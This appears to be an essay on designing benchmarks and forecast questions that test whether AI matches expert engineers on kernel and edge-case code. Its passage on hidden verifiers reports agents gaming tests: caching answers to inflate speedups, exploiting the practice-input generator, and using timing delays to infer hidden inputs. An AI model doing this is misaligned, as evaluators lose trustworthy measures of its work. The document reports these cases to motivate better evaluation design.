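| Kind of code | Tasks | What experts and AI both get | AI matches the experts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Ordinary programming jobs with some rare inputs | Eight hours, the codebase and its history | Its programs fail on rare inputs no more often than theirs |
| Unusual hardware | Kernels for a chip released after the model's training ended | Two to eight weeks, the chip, its compiler and its manual | Its kernels are correct as often as the typical expert's, and as fast |
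| Performance-critical code | Production kernels that a company wants to speed up | Eight hours, and instructions that only speed matters | Its kernels are correct as often as the typical expert's, and as fast |
| Novel problems | Problems that a team has tried and failed to solve, on a list fixed in advance | A month, and a program that scores attempts | It solves at least as many as they do |

The organizers should draw tasks at random from experts' real backlogs so that they can't pick tasks that suit one side. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends launching a benchmark when leading models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who suggests tasks so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero. Choosing such hard tasks keeps a benchmark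 useful for longer, but it leaves out the work that AI already does well, so it would make parity seem further away than it is.

A backlog can have the same bias. Engineers now give many easy jobs to agents as soon as the jobs come in, so those left on the list are harder than average. The organizers should therefore sample from all jobs as they arrive.

Rare inputs need their own score because they barely affect an overall average. Testing on a new chip prevents a model from relying on code it saw in training, and the experts should be new to the chip too. If no suitable chip is available, an invented instruction set like the one in Hume's puzzles can replace it, though the test will be somewhat less realistic.

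The experts and the AI should have equal time and tools, so that neither starts with a solution the other had to discover. The experts should also earn a bonus for faster code, so that they don't stop once it is fast enough. Whether they may use AI changes what the test measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone beats people alone but loses to the mixed teams, it has matched unaided experts, though a company would still gain from employing them.

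When code needs human judgment, reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an AI wrote it. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many human patches too, so a rejection rate for AI code means little unless the reviewers also see human code. Reviewers may still recognize an AI model's style after the names are removed, which the organizers can check by asking them to guess who wrote each patch.

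The verifier should be unpublished because agents exploit what they know about a test. Budanaz and colleagues describe a program that seemed 5,309 times as fast as the original on fixed inputs because it stored and reused its answer, but was 20 times as fast on new inputs. In another task, agents could read the code that generated practice inputs, and it always put the only match in the same part of a list. Twelve of their final programs searched that part first, so they gave wrong answers when there was an earlier match elsewhere. The hidden verifier included such a match in every input and rejected all twelve.

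A verifier can leak information about its hidden inputs even if it returns only a speedup. One agent submitted code that paused for different lengths of time depending on the hidden inputs, to try to infer them from the reported speedup. This didn't improve its final grade, because the grading used a second set of secret inputs.

Keeping a test secret may not keep it useful for long. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close to tell apart. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated. The team recommends making tests larger and regularly adding new tasks.

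### Scores with room above the expert

A benchmark can also saturate because of how it scores results. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the results of 145 models on ALE-Bench's contest problems. When the pass mark was the median human's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten were statistically tied. Raising it to the contest winner's score separated some of the newer models, but 89% of the older ones then scored zero on every problem.

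They propose a score that keeps rising after a model overtakes the expert. For running speed, it is

score = log(AI's speedup) / log(expert's speedup)

with both speedups measured against the same baseline. An incorrect program scores 0, and the score for any task stays between 0 and 3. Suppose a kernel takes 12 milliseconds and an expert cuts that to 4, a speedup of 3. An AI system that reaches 6 milliseconds scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. It scores 1 at 4 milliseconds and 1.26 at 3 milliseconds. A score of 3 would take a 27-fold speedup, and if that happened often, the expert's version was probably a weak target.

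The organizers can keep the expert's program and time it again on whatever machine they use to test later models, so they don't have to hire experts for every new model as long as the tasks stay secret.

The average score can't establish parity by itself. A system that scores 2 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half averages 1, the same as the expert, but it is useless on half the tasks. The organizers should also report how often the system matched the expert and how often its code was wrong.

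### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an AI system completes n independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

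Running one program on 300 inputs doesn't count as 300 tasks, because a single bug can cause many failures. Huawei's CANN Bench ran thousands of hidden cases, but they covered only 53 operations. Even if every kernel had passed, the upper limit on the share of kernels with a bug would have been nearly 6%.

Experts' time is likely to be a large part of the cost. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the median software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, and the top tenth earned more than $214,670. At 2,080 working hours a year, that is about $65 and $103 an hour. If an expert spends eight hours on each of 300 tasks, the 2,400 hours would cost about $157,000 at the median wage and $248,000 at the higher one. Benefits, equipment and the verifier would cost extra. If the tasks were 300 kernels for a new chip,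 each taking two to eight weeks, the experts' time would cost $2.5 million to $9.9 million at the higher wage.

A test that allows no failures would also reject many good systems. A system that fails on 0.2% of tasks has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but requires more tasks:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed to show a failure rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a 0.2% failure rate passes | Experts' wages at $103 an hour |
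|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% | $248,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 75% | $392,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 87% | $520,000 |

AI may not need a failure rate below 1% to match experts, because experts fail too. Comparing the two failure rates directly takes even more tasks. If experts and AI both fail 1% of the time, each would need to do about 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the AI's rate is at most one percentage point higher. At eight hours per task, the experts' wages would be about $1 million.

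Companies could save most of this money by using jobs their experts have already finished, if they recorded the hours and any bugs that turned up later. Chan and colleagues note that adding an AI system to a comparison costs little once the human results exist. However, those engineers weren't competing and may have stopped early.

Novel problems are the hardest to test this way, because the experts will solve few of them. If an AI system solved five of 50 and the experts solved two, the difference could easily be luck. If the two sides were equally good and produced seven solutions between them, the AI would account for at least five more than a fifth of the time.

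### A model forecast question

A checkable question about performance-critical code might be: "Before January 1, 2028, will an AI system match the median of ten experienced engineers at speeding up GPU kernels?" Its resolution criteria could be:

1. An independent organizer draws 30 kernels at random from jobs that at least five companies logged during the previous three months. None of the code is public.
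2. Ten engineers, each with at least three years of paid experience with kernels for that type of GPU, spend eight hours on every kernel. They don't use AI, and they earn a bonus for speed.
3. The AI system gets one eight-hour attempt at each kernel, with the same GPU, documentation and ordinary tools, and no human help. Each attempt costs no more than an engineer's wages for the day.
4. An unpublished verifier runs every kernel on ordinary inputs and on at least 100 rare ones. A kernel that gives any wrong answer gets a speedup of 1, as if nobody had changed the original.
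5. For each kernel, the target is the median of the ten engineers' speedups. The AI system has to reach the target on at least 15 kernels, and the geometric mean of its speedups has to be at least that of the targets. It also can't have more incorrect kernels than the median engineer.
6. The organizer announces the test before it starts, and each company can enter one system, once. The answer is yes if any system passes. It is no if at least one test takes place by the deadline and no system passes. If nobody runs a test, the question is void.

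The limit of one entry matters because a system with a 20% chance of passing would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The engineers would work 2,400 hours in total, so their wages would again be about $248,000 before bonuses.

Forecasters should allow for the chance that a system exactly as good as the median engineer fails the test through bad luck. Passing would be good evidence that a system matches engineers on speed but much weaker evidence that it matches them on reliability, because a system with a 10% failure rate could still write 30 correct kernels in a row.

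The LEAP panel of AI experts and superforecasters could forecast when AI will match expert engineers on this kind of code. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra thinks such panels may be the most flexible forecasting tool available, because panelists explain their reasoning and others can later check who was right.

### Early, late and misleading signs

Until someone runs such a test, forecasters have to rely on partial evidence. CSET expects benchmark results to change early, because AI must be able to do a job before companies can use it for that job. Evidence from inside companies comes later but reflects real work.

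| Sign | Type | How to measure or check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written kernels lose less accuracy on unseen inputs | Early | Compare the share that are correct on visible and hidden inputs |
| AI writes competitive kernels sooner after a chip's release | Early | Count the days until an AI-written kernel comes within 10% of the best human one |
| AI does better on tasks with vague goals or a lot of context | Early | Have experts do the same tasks, and review both results blind |
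| Companies accept hard code that AI both wrote and reviewed | Late | Track the share of such changes and how many turn out to have bugs |
| Experts can no longer improve AI's code | Late | Give experts the finished code for another eight hours |
| Companies stop hiring for the skill | Late | Count job openings for kernel engineers, not for all developers |
| AI achieves a large speedup over a weak baseline | Misleading | Compare the result with well-tuned code or the hardware limit |
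| The best of many agents' results matches the expert | Misleading | Look at each agent's own success rate |
| The top models all get similar scores on a benchmark | Misleading | Find out what experts score on it |

AgentKernelArena's tests on new matrix sizes showed that accuracy on unseen inputs still has room to improve. The delay after a chip's release is harder to interpret, because a manufacturer can shorten it by publishing more examples or giving an AI company early access. Comparing it with the delay for human teams on the same chip would make it easier to interpret.

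Public results may also lag behind what AI can do, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

Cotra would also like to know what share of code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is more informative than the share AI wrote, but a company could raise it just by reviewing less carefully. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how many AI outputs have defects, how serious the defects are and how long they take to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that such figures come late, and that the proposal doesn't specify when automation has gone too far. For parity, a natural threshold is the defect rate of experts' own code after equally careful review.

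In the MLSys contest, human guidance still seemed to make the Baidu team's AI-written kernels faster. If experts with a full day and a strong incentive could no longer speed up an agent's kernels, that would be strong evidence that the agent had at least matched them on those kernels.

Hiring is a poor guide to when AI matches expert engineers. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until AI can do all of it, so companies might hire more researchers shortly before they need none. CSET notes that a company could stop relying on its staff before it changes whom it hires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% growth in software developer jobs from 2025 to 2035, but it counts about 1.7 million developers as one occupation, so a collapse in demand for kernel engineers would hardly affect the total.

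Pooled results can make AI look better than any single agent, as when Chen and colleagues combined ten submissions. Similar scores among the top models don't prove that they have mastered the tasks, because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, models can also cluster far below an expert's score.
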